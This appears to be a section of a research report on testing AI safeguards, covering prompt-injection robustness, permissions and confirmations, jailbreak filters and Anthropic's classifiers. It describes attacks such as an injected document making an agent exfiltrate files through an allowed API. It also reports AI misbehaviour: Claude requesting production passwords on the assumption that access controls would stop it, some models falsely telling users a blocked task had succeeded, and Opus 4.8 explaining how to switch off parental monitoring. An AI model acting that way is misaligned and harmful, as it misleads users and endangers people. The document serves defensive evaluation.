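Robustness to prompt injection has not improved steadily with newer models. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, which it replaced, and Anthropic places it between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 across the surfaces it tested. Anthropic reports that its safeguards closed the gap in practice, so here, too, a test of the product would have missed the decline in the model's robustness.

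According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Auto Mode was on. Auto Mode is a feature of products such as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. It scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it and blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without Auto Mode, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5.

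The zero applies to the product, and the model alone still follows some injections. Even if real attacks resemble the test scenarios, zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The 3.7% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 129, so it may have a different denominator, such as the number of injections the model encountered. It is therefore unwise to subtract one figure from the other and attribute a reduction of exactly 3.7 points to Auto Mode.

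### Permissions and confirmations

An injection does harm only if the model obeys it and the software then carries out the action. Operators can work on the second condition with permissions, which limit what a tool will do, and with confirmation steps, which ask the user before an action runs. The chance of harm from one injection is roughly

P(model obeys) × P(software allows the action) × P(user approves it)

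Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model in the booking assistant obeys 10% of the hidden instructions to send a passport number to a stranger, whatever the surrounding software allows. If the assistant can message anybody, all of those attempts succeed and the rate of harm is 10%. If the software asks the customer first, and customers approve one such request in five without reading it, the rate falls to 2%. If the assistant can write only to hotels where the customer has a booking, none of the attempts succeed.

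In some runs of Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, a program blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from tool results. With the neutral prompt, this reduced the share of runs in which private data reached the answer by 6 to 31 percentage points across all six models. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the program. The experiment could have missed a change of less than 10 to 13 points, so a small deterrent effect is possible.

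One run shows that a model may rely on other safeguards, and so shouldn't be the only one. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak, resolved not to help bypass security, and decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then made tool calls requesting four production passwords and keys. Access controls blocked those calls, but in other runs Claude made the same sort of assumption about tools that had no controls.

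Whether a permission lowers the published success rate depends on what the tester counts. Cartagena and Teixeira count a forbidden call when the model attempts it, so blocking the call can't directly improve the score. A test that checks whether a password left the operator's systems would count a blocked call as a failed attack. Both counts are useful, and a report should give them separately. The attempt rate predicts what will happen if a later update loosens the permissions.

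Permissions fail when they are too broad. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, researchers at the security company PromptArmor placed a document containing a hidden prompt injection in a folder that a user had shared with the agent. VentureBeat reported that the injection got Claude to send out confidential files without anyone's approval. Cowork's sandbox restricted where the agent could send data, but the attack sent the files through Anthropic's own API, which the sandbox allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5.

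Checking calls one at a time can also miss harm that results from combining several harmless-looking calls. An agent might read a list of patients and then a list of prescriptions, both of which it is allowed to see, and combine them into something it is not allowed to disclose. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack by Li and colleagues that chains harmless calls and succeeds more than 90% of the time. They also noticed that when a call was blocked, some models tried other tools or reported to the user that the task had succeeded.

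A confirmation step works only if the user understands the request. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to Anthropic's advice that Cowork users watch for suspicious actions, because he thought it unfair to ask this of non-programmers. A question such as "Send your passport number to this address?" is easy to answer, but few people can judge a command that an agent is about to run on their computer. Asking about every step would also train users to click yes. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask only before actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as paying for a room, and to look up prices without asking.

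Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Separating the two is therefore a simple precaution where the product allows it. The part of the booking assistant that reads hotel pages doesn't need the passport number, and if it never receives the number, no hidden instruction can make it send the number to anyone.

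## How much do input and output classifiers block?

The best filters stop nearly all published jailbreaks that researchers have tried on them. Several others miss more than half of the attempts made with some attacks, and filters with high detection rates often block many harmless requests. Most filters also do badly on the failures that have embarrassed companies, few of which involved an attack. Anthropic reports large reductions in harmful output on weapons and hacking. For weapons, it also reports a very low rate of blocked requests.

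### Three kinds of classifier

The most common kind is a separate text classifier, a model trained only to label text. Mistral AI sells one that scores text in each of nine categories, and the operator's software compares each score with a threshold. In an example from *Mistral Moderation 2411*, a request scores 0.3 for sexual content against a threshold of 0.1, so the service blocks it and returns an error. With a threshold of 0.4, the request would have reached the model.

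A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge when it is given a text and a written policy and asked whether the text breaks the policy. Operators can change the policy by editing a prompt, without collecting training data, but judges can be slow. Xin and colleagues measured about 7 seconds and one US cent per sample for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, compared with 0.03 seconds for the text classifier LlamaGuard.

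The third kind, an activation probe, reads the guarded model's hidden states, also called activations, as Park and colleagues' probe did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built to detect requests and answers about weapons. After each token (a word or part of a word), it computes

harm score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of the model's activations at that token, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A single odd word can produce a high score, so the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens and compares that average with a threshold.

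A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations. But only the company running the model can read its activations, so a travel agency that uses a model through an API can add a text classifier or a judge, but not a probe.

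### Measuring a filter

Three rates describe how well a filter works:

- Detection rate = harmful samples flagged ÷ all harmful samples
- Pass rate = harmful samples flagged at neither the input nor the output ÷ all harmful samples
- False positive rate = harmless samples flagged ÷ all harmless samples

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false positive rate. A filter that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

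The pass rate includes attempts that the model would refuse, so it is only an upper limit on an attack's success rate against the product. The attack's success rate on the bare model is also an upper limit.

### Ten jailbreaks and six filters

Xin and colleagues ran ten published attacks on seven models, using their 417 harmful prompts, then checked which attempts each of six filters would have flagged. The filters were LlamaGuard, o3, OpenAI's moderation API, PromptGuard and InjecGuard (which detect jailbreaks and injections), and GradSafe. GradSafe examines how a model's parameters would have to change for the model to agree to the request.

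The table shows four of the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The first column of figures gives the attack success rate with no filter, and the other columns give pass rates. The last two rows show how the filters handled the original harmful prompts without a jailbreak, and their harmless counterparts.

| % | Success, no filter | OpenAI API | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
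|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 54 | 13 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| DrAttack | 33 | 38 | 24 | 0 | 66 | 92 | 2 |
| CodeChameleon | 44 | 56 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Plain harmful prompts missed | – | 23 | 4 | 0 | 53 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | – | 5 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 12 | 14 |

PromptGuard flagged every attack, but it also flagged every harmless prompt (last row), so its detection rate doesn't show whether it can tell the two apart.

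The other filters have very different weaknesses. GradSafe flagged 97% of the plain harmful prompts but none of the CodeChameleon attempts, which present the request as a programming task. InjecGuard flagged every CodeChameleon attempt but missed more than half of the plain harmful prompts, perhaps because its developers trained it to spot injected instructions rather than dangerous subjects. An operator can't assume a filter's detection rate for one kind of input will hold for another.

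Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack, and that earlier research may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The second conclusion is reasonable, because TAP succeeded 98% of the time on Qwen alone but could have succeeded at most 9% with LlamaGuard in place.

"At least one filter" describes a system that runs all six filters and blocks whatever any of them flags, which doesn't match any product. PromptGuard would make that system block every harmless prompt in the test. Without PromptGuard, the other five filters would block between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. An operator might run only one of these filters. With the OpenAI API alone, 56% of the CodeChameleon attempts would get through the filter, although the model would refuse some of them.

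The best evidence for filters in this study is the result for o3 used alone. On Qwen, no attack got past o3 more than 3% of the time, but o3 added seven seconds of delay and blocked 14% of the harmless prompts.

Some of the paper's other figures can't be right. For the PAIR attack on GPT-4o, it reports a 99% input detection rate and a 29% pass rate for PromptGuard, but the pass rate can't exceed 1% if the filter flags 99% of the inputs. The GPT-4-Turbo results contain similar contradictions, so the open models' results are a safer basis for conclusions.

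### What a false positive rate means for users

The test's harmless prompts were deliberately difficult. They included requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved and a poem about the Holocaust. A few of the labels are also debatable. The researchers count a request for a Twitter thread on the most common ways people die by suicide as harmless, but many operators would want a filter to block it.

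Ordinary users should therefore see fewer wrong blocks than these rates suggest, but wrong blocks can still far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and LlamaGuard performs as it did in the test, flagging 96% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 96 harmful ones and about 6,000 harmless ones, so more than 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

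To find out the real cost, a developer has to measure refusals on actual traffic. Few studies outside the AI companies can do this.

### The same model as assistant and judge

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) compares several safeguards on one task. Tessa was a scripted chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended in 2023 after the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help. Reddy and Reddy built a similar assistant with Gemma 2 2B, a very small language model, and sent it 50 harmful and 50 safe prompts under six arrangements. The harmful prompts asked for things like calorie targets, which would be fine in most products but not in this one.

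| Arrangement | Harmful prompts blocked (of 50) | Text processed, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Generic system prompt | 2 | 1.0× |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.4× |
| Keyword filter | 26 | 1.0× |
| Judge reads the request | 47 or 50 | 2.1× |
| Judge reads the draft answer | 50 | 2.1× |
| Model writes its answer and a verdict together | 50 | 1.5× |

The paper's text gives 47 for the judge that reads the request, but its table gives 50.

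Gemma was both the assistant and the judge. As the assistant, it failed to refuse 39 of the 50 harmful prompts even with strict instructions, but it flagged all or nearly all of them when its only task was to check them. Small models may be much better at detecting forbidden requests than at refusing them while acting as an assistant. If so, an operator could get a lot of protection by making a second call to a model it already uses to check each prompt.

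However, Reddy and Reddy don't report how many of the 50 safe prompts each arrangement flagged, although they counted them, and they acknowledge that they have no estimate of precision on safe prompts. A judge that rejected everything would also have blocked 50 out of 50, and that possibility is hard to dismiss with a model this small. Even if the judge was accurate, a perfect score on 50 prompts is compatible with missing up to about 6% of similar ones.

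The last arrangement saves money by having the model add a verdict after its answer. The software holds back the answer until it has read the verdict, so the user can't watch the answer appear word by word. The software discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable, whereas Microsoft's default lets a request through unfiltered if the filter is down.

### Filters and real incidents

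Jailbreak tests show how filters handle deliberate attacks. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead collected 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot had publicly failed, such as one in which Microsoft's Tay denied the Holocaust. They wrote a corrected version of each conversation and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. They also tested three general-purpose models as judges. The table shows seven of the moderation systems and one judge.

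| System | Real failures flagged (%) | Corrected versions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 12 | 0 |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 43 | 18 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49 | 1 |
| Lakera | 56 | 49 |
| LangChain evaluator | 69 | 12 |
| LLM Guard | 76 | 51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 90 | 7 |

The last column divides the paper's false-alarm counts by the 68 corrected (safe) conversations. The paper's "FPR" column instead divides them by all the conversations the system flagged. That gives a rate of 40% for LLM Guard, which flagged 51% of the safe conversations.

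OpenAI's moderation API caught 77% of the plain harmful prompts in Xin and colleagues' test but only 12% of these failures, probably mainly because they were a different kind of problem. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a classifier can't detect without access to the facts. Others involved a chatbot insulting its owner or promising discounts, and a filter for violence and hate isn't designed to catch promises of discounts. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute only 15% of the incidents to intentional abuse.

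Lakera and LLM Guard flagged many failures, but also about half of the corrected conversations. Lakera barely distinguished failures from corrected conversations. Azure's filter caught fewer failures but raised only one false alarm, so it would be much more practical to use.

The scoring also favoured systems that couldn't assess a whole conversation. For these, the researchers checked both sides' messages in the failed version but only the chatbot's messages in the corrected one. A filter that objected to the user's question therefore scored a success on the failed version and no false alarm on the corrected one, even though it would have blocked the question both times in a real product.

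The judges did best, with detection rates of 75% to 90% and false positive rates of 3% to 7%. They had an advantage because their prompt listed the benchmark's ten categories of failure, including damage to the company's brand. Their training data may also have included news reports of some incidents. Still, any operator could give a judge a similar list for its own product, so part of that advantage is available in practice.

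### A grade with and without moderation

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded two Mistral AI models with and without a filter on their answers. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B both received "Fair" through the ordinary API and "Good" with output moderation.

The grades compare each system with a reference built from two of the safer small open models. "Fair" means between 1.5 and 3 times as many violating answers as the reference, and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. A change from "Fair" to "Good" could therefore mean that moderation removed almost none of the violations (if the ratio fell from 1.51 to 1.49), about five-sixths of them (if it fell from 3 to 0.5), or any share in between.

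The ordinary API, which got the lower grade, may not have been a bare model either, because MLCommons defines an API configuration as one or more models "and/or other mitigations". The comparison is good evidence that adding moderation helped, but it's too coarse to show how much, and the grades don't account for any harmless answers that moderation blocked.

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons

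Developers of the most capable models have concentrated their classifiers on a few subjects where one detailed answer could contribute to mass casualties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of each kind, which the researchers used to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

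Anthropic reports that classifiers for chemical weapons cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data. Refusals on real claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The paper's other main result comes from a different set of classifiers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its test questions. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. But the system they attacked was an early prototype, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it refused far more requests than later versions. The 3,000 hours therefore can't be combined with the 0.38 points to describe one system that was this robust and added so few refusals.

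The exercise also revealed a fault outside the classifiers that testing the output classifier alone would not have revealed. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the software was letting through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

### The 2026 version

The newer system has two stages. A probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't block anything by itself.

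Combining a probe with a text classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the two disagreed more often than two text classifiers did. The combination also beat a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a "serious jailbreak" is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

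| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

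The clearest result is the reduction in computing overhead. Anthropic puts the extra computation for the final design at about 1%, which makes it practical to check every conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but most of that drop must have a cause other than the new design, such as different thresholds or training. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs above it in the table.

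The evidence that the third design is harder to jailbreak is only suggestive. At the older design's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, but if discoveries were random, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the rewards and test questions changed, although the researchers think the choice of model made little difference. Attackers who adapt to a filter do better than fixed sets of attacks. Experts working outside the bounty programme eventually found universal jailbreaks for the third design.

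A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which is low enough that most people would never notice. But the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so a chemist could be refused regularly despite the low overall rate.

### Hacking tasks with the safeguards on and off

Similar probes guard Claude against misuse for hacking. By default they block work that is almost always malicious, such as developing computer worms, and work that is sometimes legitimate but very risky, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). They allow activities with many ordinary uses, such as looking for flaws in software.

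Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 and its predecessor with and without these safeguards. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, the model has to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description. In the Firefox test, it has to turn crashes in an old version of the browser into a working attack, with partial credit for partial progress.

| Tasks at least partly solved (%) | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
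|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1 | 7.1 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| Firefox | 35.2 | 0 | 68.8 | 0 |

On CyberGym, the default safeguards reduced Opus 4.8's successes from about 1,190 tasks to about 15. Opus 4.8 is better at hacking than Opus 4.7, but someone testing it with these safeguards would find it worse.

The effect was weaker in a third test, where the model had to find an unknown flaw and begin to exploit it. Opus 4.8 reached the second of five levels on 18.1% of targets without safeguards and on 4.9% with them. By default, the classifiers allow models to find flaws, which may explain the weaker effect.

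These tests measure how much ability the safeguards remove when the model receives a plain assignment. Nobody tried to get around the classifiers, so the 1.0% is not an attack success rate and may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

Software companies routinely reproduce known flaws in order to fix them, and a filter that stops nearly all of CyberGym would probably stop much of that work too. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for an exemption, so two customers using Opus 4.8 could get very different results from the same request, depending on whether Anthropic has approved their accounts.

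## Can a result on the bare model be carried over to the product?

If a product adds only blocking layers to the bare model, the attack success rate measured on the bare model is an upper limit for the same attacks on the product. The product's actual rate may be far lower. The limit can fail if the product also changes what the model reads or sends some requests to a different model.

### A claim about lower bounds

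For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest in which expert red-teamers won prizes for successful prompt injections. The contestants attacked Opus 4.8 and other models without knowing which was which, in 12 scenarios covering tool use, coding and browsing. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, such as probes that detect injections. Anthropic therefore calls the results "a lower bound for the practical robustness of the deployed systems".

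If the bare model's robustness is a lower bound on the product's, attacks should succeed no more often on the product than on the bare model. For example, if 5% of the injections worked on the bare model, the claim implies that at most 5% would work on a product built around it.

### When the claim must be true

Take one attack on a product whose only addition is a filter. Let y be the bare model's answer to the attack, and let h(y) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The filter either delivers y or replaces it with a block message, so the user receives a text z that is one or the other. As long as the block message itself is harmless,

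h(z) ≤ h(y)

If the model's answer was harmless, the user gets either that answer or the block message, both of which are harmless. If the answer was harmful, the filter either blocks it or misses it, and if it misses, the user gets what the bare model would have given. The same argument covers an input filter, which either stops a request or passes it on unchanged. Adding up h over a list of attacks shows that the product's attack success rate can't exceed the model's, and a second filter can't raise the rate either.

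The bare model's over-refusal rate is the lowest that a product with added filters could have. A filter can block a harmless request that the model would have answered, but it can't make the model answer a request that it refuses.

The proof assumes that the bare model and the product are tested with the same attacks, in the same context, and that the same model answers them. It also treats each attack as one request and one answer. When an agent works in a loop, a blocked tool call changes what the model reads at the next step, and the agent may try something else. The limit still holds if the software ends the task at the first block.

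### Safeguards that do more than block

Anthropic's own test results are mostly consistent with its claim. In the coding test for the same card, an attacker with 200 attempts never did better with safeguards on than with them off. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking, the attacker achieved 57.5% of its goals without safeguards and 37.5% with them.

The computer-use test is less reassuring. It had 14 goals, and the table shows how many of them the attacker achieved within 200 attempts, converted from Anthropic's percentages.

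| Goals achieved, of 14 | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 9 | 9 |
| Opus 4.7, thinking | 1 | 2 |
| Opus 4.7, no thinking | 3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 6 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | 9 | 11 |
| Mythos Preview, thinking | 3 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, no thinking | 2 | 2 |

Anthropic attributes the increase for Opus 4.8 to a single goal, on which the attacker succeeded in none of 200 attempts without safeguards and in one of 200 with them. It found no statistically significant change. This explanation is reasonable for Opus 4.8, but five of the eight counts rose and none fell. Chance could still explain that pattern, because every row uses the same 14 goals and a few borderline goals could affect several rows.

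Two features of the test could also matter, because the proof assumes that the attacks stay the same and that safeguards only block. The attacker adapts, so it probably sent different attacks once the safeguards were on. The safeguards may also steer the model, which the proof doesn't cover. When developers use Claude's computer-use tool, Anthropic runs classifiers that look for injections in screenshots and steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation.

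A perfect attacker would do no better with a pure filter in place than without one, since any attack that gets past the filter would also work on the bare model. But real attackers search imperfectly, so one run of 200 attempts may find something that another misses.

### Products that change the context or the model

Deployed systems usually add more than filters, and the Opus 4.8 card includes a case where adding a system prompt made a model behave worse. Sonnet 4.6 behaved inappropriately in 5% of Anthropic's child-safety conversations without a system prompt and in 16% with the claude.ai system prompt, a difference larger than the error margins. For Opus 4.7, the same prompt lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

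The child-safety result doesn't refute what Anthropic wrote about the contest, because the contest concerned prompt injection. But it does show that Sonnet 4.6 can be less safe in the app than on the API. In Park and colleagues' experiments, ordinary role prompts broke the limit by much more, and memory and retrieval often raised failure rates too.

Routing can raise the product's failure rate above the bare model's, even if the context stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 attack prompts. The product sends the 300 most suspicious prompts to model B, which gives harmful answers to 30 of them. Even if A gives no harmful answers to the other 700, the product fails on 3% of the prompts, compared with 2% for A alone. If B is much less capable, its 30 harmful answers may do less damage than A's 20, but a success rate doesn't measure damage.

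A tester who has results for both models can still set a weaker upper limit on the product's failure rate. The product can fail only on prompts where at least one of the models would fail, so its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the two models' failure rates on the full list of prompts.

### A correct limit can still mislead

The browser test for Opus 4.8 used injections that professional red-teamers had found by attacking Opus 4.7. With thinking on, at least one injection worked against Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in 5 with them. For the more capable Mythos Preview, the counts were 18 without safeguards and 8 with them.

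The bare-model results were upper limits for both models, consistent with Anthropic's claim, but they did not predict which model would do better with safeguards. Mythos Preview looked far safer on its own, but Opus 4.8 did slightly better once safeguards were added, although three scenarios are too few to show that this small difference is real. A company that chose between them on the bare-model results might have paid for an advantage that mostly disappears in a protected product.

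### What two separate rates imply

Researchers often publish one failure rate for a model and another for a filter. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model gives a harmful answer, and q the share that get past the filter, whether or not the answer is harmful. The product fails only when both happen, and r is the share of attempts in which they do.

Since r counts only attempts that belong to both groups, it can't be larger than either p or q. For the lower limit, consider the attempts that belong to at least one group. Their share is p + q − r, because adding p and q counts the overlap twice. That share can't exceed 1, so r must be at least p + q − 1. It also can't be negative, which gives

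max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ r ≤ min(p, q)

Multiplying the two rates, p and q, gives r only if the model's failures and the filter's misses are independent, which they usually aren't. An output filter should flag harmful answers more often than refusals, which makes r smaller than pq. In the first section's example, multiplying the model's 40% by the pass rate of 60% would have given 24%, but the true rate was 10%. A disguised request can make r larger than pq, because the disguise may fool both the model and the filter.

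Xin and colleagues publish both rates for AutoDAN attacks and OpenAI's moderation filter. The table works out the limits for two of their models.

| % | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a harmful answer (p) | 17 | 98 |
| Attempt gets past the filter (q) | 57 | 37 |
| Lowest possible rate for the product | 0 | 35 |
| Rate if independent (pq) | 9.7 | 36.3 |
| Highest possible rate for the product | 17 | 37 |

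For Llama-2-7B, p + q − 1 is negative, so the lower limit is zero. The filter might have stopped every successful attack or none of them, and the two published rates can't settle which. On the 417 prompts in the test, that means anywhere from 0 to 71 harmful answers reaching the user. Mistral-7B gave a harmful answer almost every time, so nearly everything that got past the filter was harmful. Its range is only 146 to 154 answers. (The published rates are rounded, so the limits could be off by up to a percentage point.)

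The width of the range is the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q. The two separate rates therefore give a narrow range for the product's rate if either is close to 0% or 100%, and a wide range if both are near 50%.

Even Llama's wide range is enough to rank the models. With this attack and filter, Mistral's failure rate must be at least about twice Llama's.

The pass rates alone would suggest the reverse, since more attempts got past the filter with Llama. OpenAI's filter flagged 11% of Llama's answers and 47% of Mistral's. Xin and colleagues argue that jailbreaks that succeed on the two Llama models they tested tend to be stealthier. That may be true, but part of the higher pass rate may also come from Llama refusing more often, since a filter is unlikely to flag a refusal.

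Researchers who have run the judge and the filter on the same attempts can avoid all this by counting the attempts that both succeed and get past the filter. Xin and colleagues chart how often each filter detects successful attacks on Mistral, but they don't chart this for Llama. Even an exact count applies only to the attacks tested, and an attacker who rewrites an attack to get past the filter changes q.

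### Removing one layer at a time

An operator with several layers may want to know how much each one contributes. Repeating the test with one layer removed at a time, leaving the others in place, can give a misleading answer, as the invented figures below illustrate. The middle column describes a product with an input filter and an output filter, and the last column describes one with web search and an email tool.

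| Layers in place (invented figures) | Harmful answers, two filters (%) | Private data leaked, search and email (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 |
| First only | 4 | 0 |
| Second only | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 12 |

Removing either filter raises the rate from 3% to 4%, so each appears to lower it by only one percentage point. An operator might then drop both to save money, which would raise the rate to 40%. The filters catch mostly the same attacks, so removing one has little effect while the other remains. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together. They add that a classifier may bring no benefit if it catches and misses the same harms as the model's own refusals.

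A product with both search and email can leak private data even if a tester who adds each tool to the bare model separately finds no leaks. The attack needs both tools, because search lets the attacker's instructions in and email lets the private data out.

Statisticians call this an interaction, and for two layers its size is

(both) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

That comes to 35 points for the filters and 12 for the tools. If the layers' effects were additive, it would be zero. A tester needs all four rows to calculate it.

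A full factorial test runs every combination of layers, which takes 2ᵏ configurations for k layers. A product with six layers (a system prompt, memory, retrieval, tools, an input classifier and an output classifier) needs 64. Testing the full product and then removing one layer at a time takes seven. Anthropic's coding test allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts per configuration. At that size, the full factorial test would need 512,000 attempts and the one-at-a-time test 56,000.

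Layers that only block don't affect what the model writes, so a tester can record the model's answers once and run the classifiers on the recordings afterwards, as researchers already do with published jailbreaks. Only the other four layers then need separate runs, which reduces the number of configurations to 16. This works for a fixed list of single requests, but not for an attacker who adapts to each block or an agent that continues after one.

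An operator who can't run even 16 configurations can test the combinations most likely to matter. These include any layer that brings in text from strangers together with any tool that can send data out, and any two filters that do the same job, with both switched off.

### Reasons to test the model alone

Filters protect a model only while requests to it pass through them. If a developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, an attacker can run the model without filters. Wang and colleagues argue that testers should assume such an attacker will also fine-tune the model, since a few rounds are generally enough to break its safeguards. A bare model's refusals are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker who has the weights could do with it.

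A version of the model with less refusal training is a better guide to what the model can do. Anthropic gave such a version of Opus 4.8 simulated social media tools and told it to run a campaign to discourage voting. It met 73% of the test's criteria for success, although Anthropic judged that it would still need substantial human direction in many steps. The ordinary version refused almost immediately, so testing it alone would not have revealed this ability.

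Filters can also fail when they are in place. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that American and British government red-teamers found vulnerabilities in its classifiers before and after deployment. Some customers don't have the filters, because providers lift them for approved security professionals and developers can opt out of the classifiers for computer use.

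Developers who build on an API also inherit whatever problems remain in the model. In one of Anthropic's child-safety conversations, an adult asked about setting up encrypted messaging with a minor. Opus 4.8 warned against hiding messages from the girl's parents. When the user then claimed to be her parent, the model accepted this and explained how to switch the parental controls used for monitoring. The claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this kind of failure, but only in Anthropic's own app.

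Model tests also help developers find the source of a weakness. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Microsoft's red team on a model that reads both text and images. The model usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared in an image. The paper attributes this to insufficient safety training. Better training would help every product that uses the model, not just the one covered by an operator's filter.

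### Reasons to test the product

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose lessons mostly concern complete products, warn that attacks developed against a model may not work on the production system. They also warn that testers who ignore filters, databases and other ordinary software will probably miss serious weaknesses.

In one operation, the team used injections in less common languages to discover the names of a product's internal functions. A second injection got the product to write a script that called those functions, and running the script let the team extract users' private data. A test of the bare model couldn't have found this attack, because a bare model has no internal functions or user data.

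The product also determines what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues point out that an assistant for novelists may need to write about crimes or sex, while a maths tutor for children shouldn't. A bare model isn't tied to a particular use, so its testers have to choose a standard that may fit no product. The consequences of a failure also depend on the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of the same model helping with creative writing in one product and summarizing patient records in another, where mistakes could do much more harm.

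In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) propose that red teams look beyond the finished product and review a system's whole life, from whether the problem needs AI at all to the system's retirement. Such a review could prevent problems that no attack would reveal, but it wouldn't produce a failure rate to compare with a model's.

These arguments rest mainly on experience and reasoning. None of the three papers reports how many attacks that worked on a model failed on a product built around it. The measured differences in earlier sections are better evidence for the papers' conclusion, but they come from a few layers at a time, not from complete commercial products.

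### Matching the test to the decision

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no consistent approach to what the testers attacked or how they reported the results. It suggests that organizers settle beforehand which version of the model they will test and which guardrails are already in place. The easiest way to settle this is to start from the decision the test should inform.

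| Decision | What to test |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights | The model after fine-tuning to remove its refusals |
| Change the model's training | The bare model |
| Offer the model to developers | The endpoint, with only the safeguards every developer gets |
| Exempt a customer from a filter | The same endpoint with that filter off |
| Launch or update an app | The complete app, including accounts with a history |
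| Drop a filter to save money | The app with and without it, and with any overlapping filter off |

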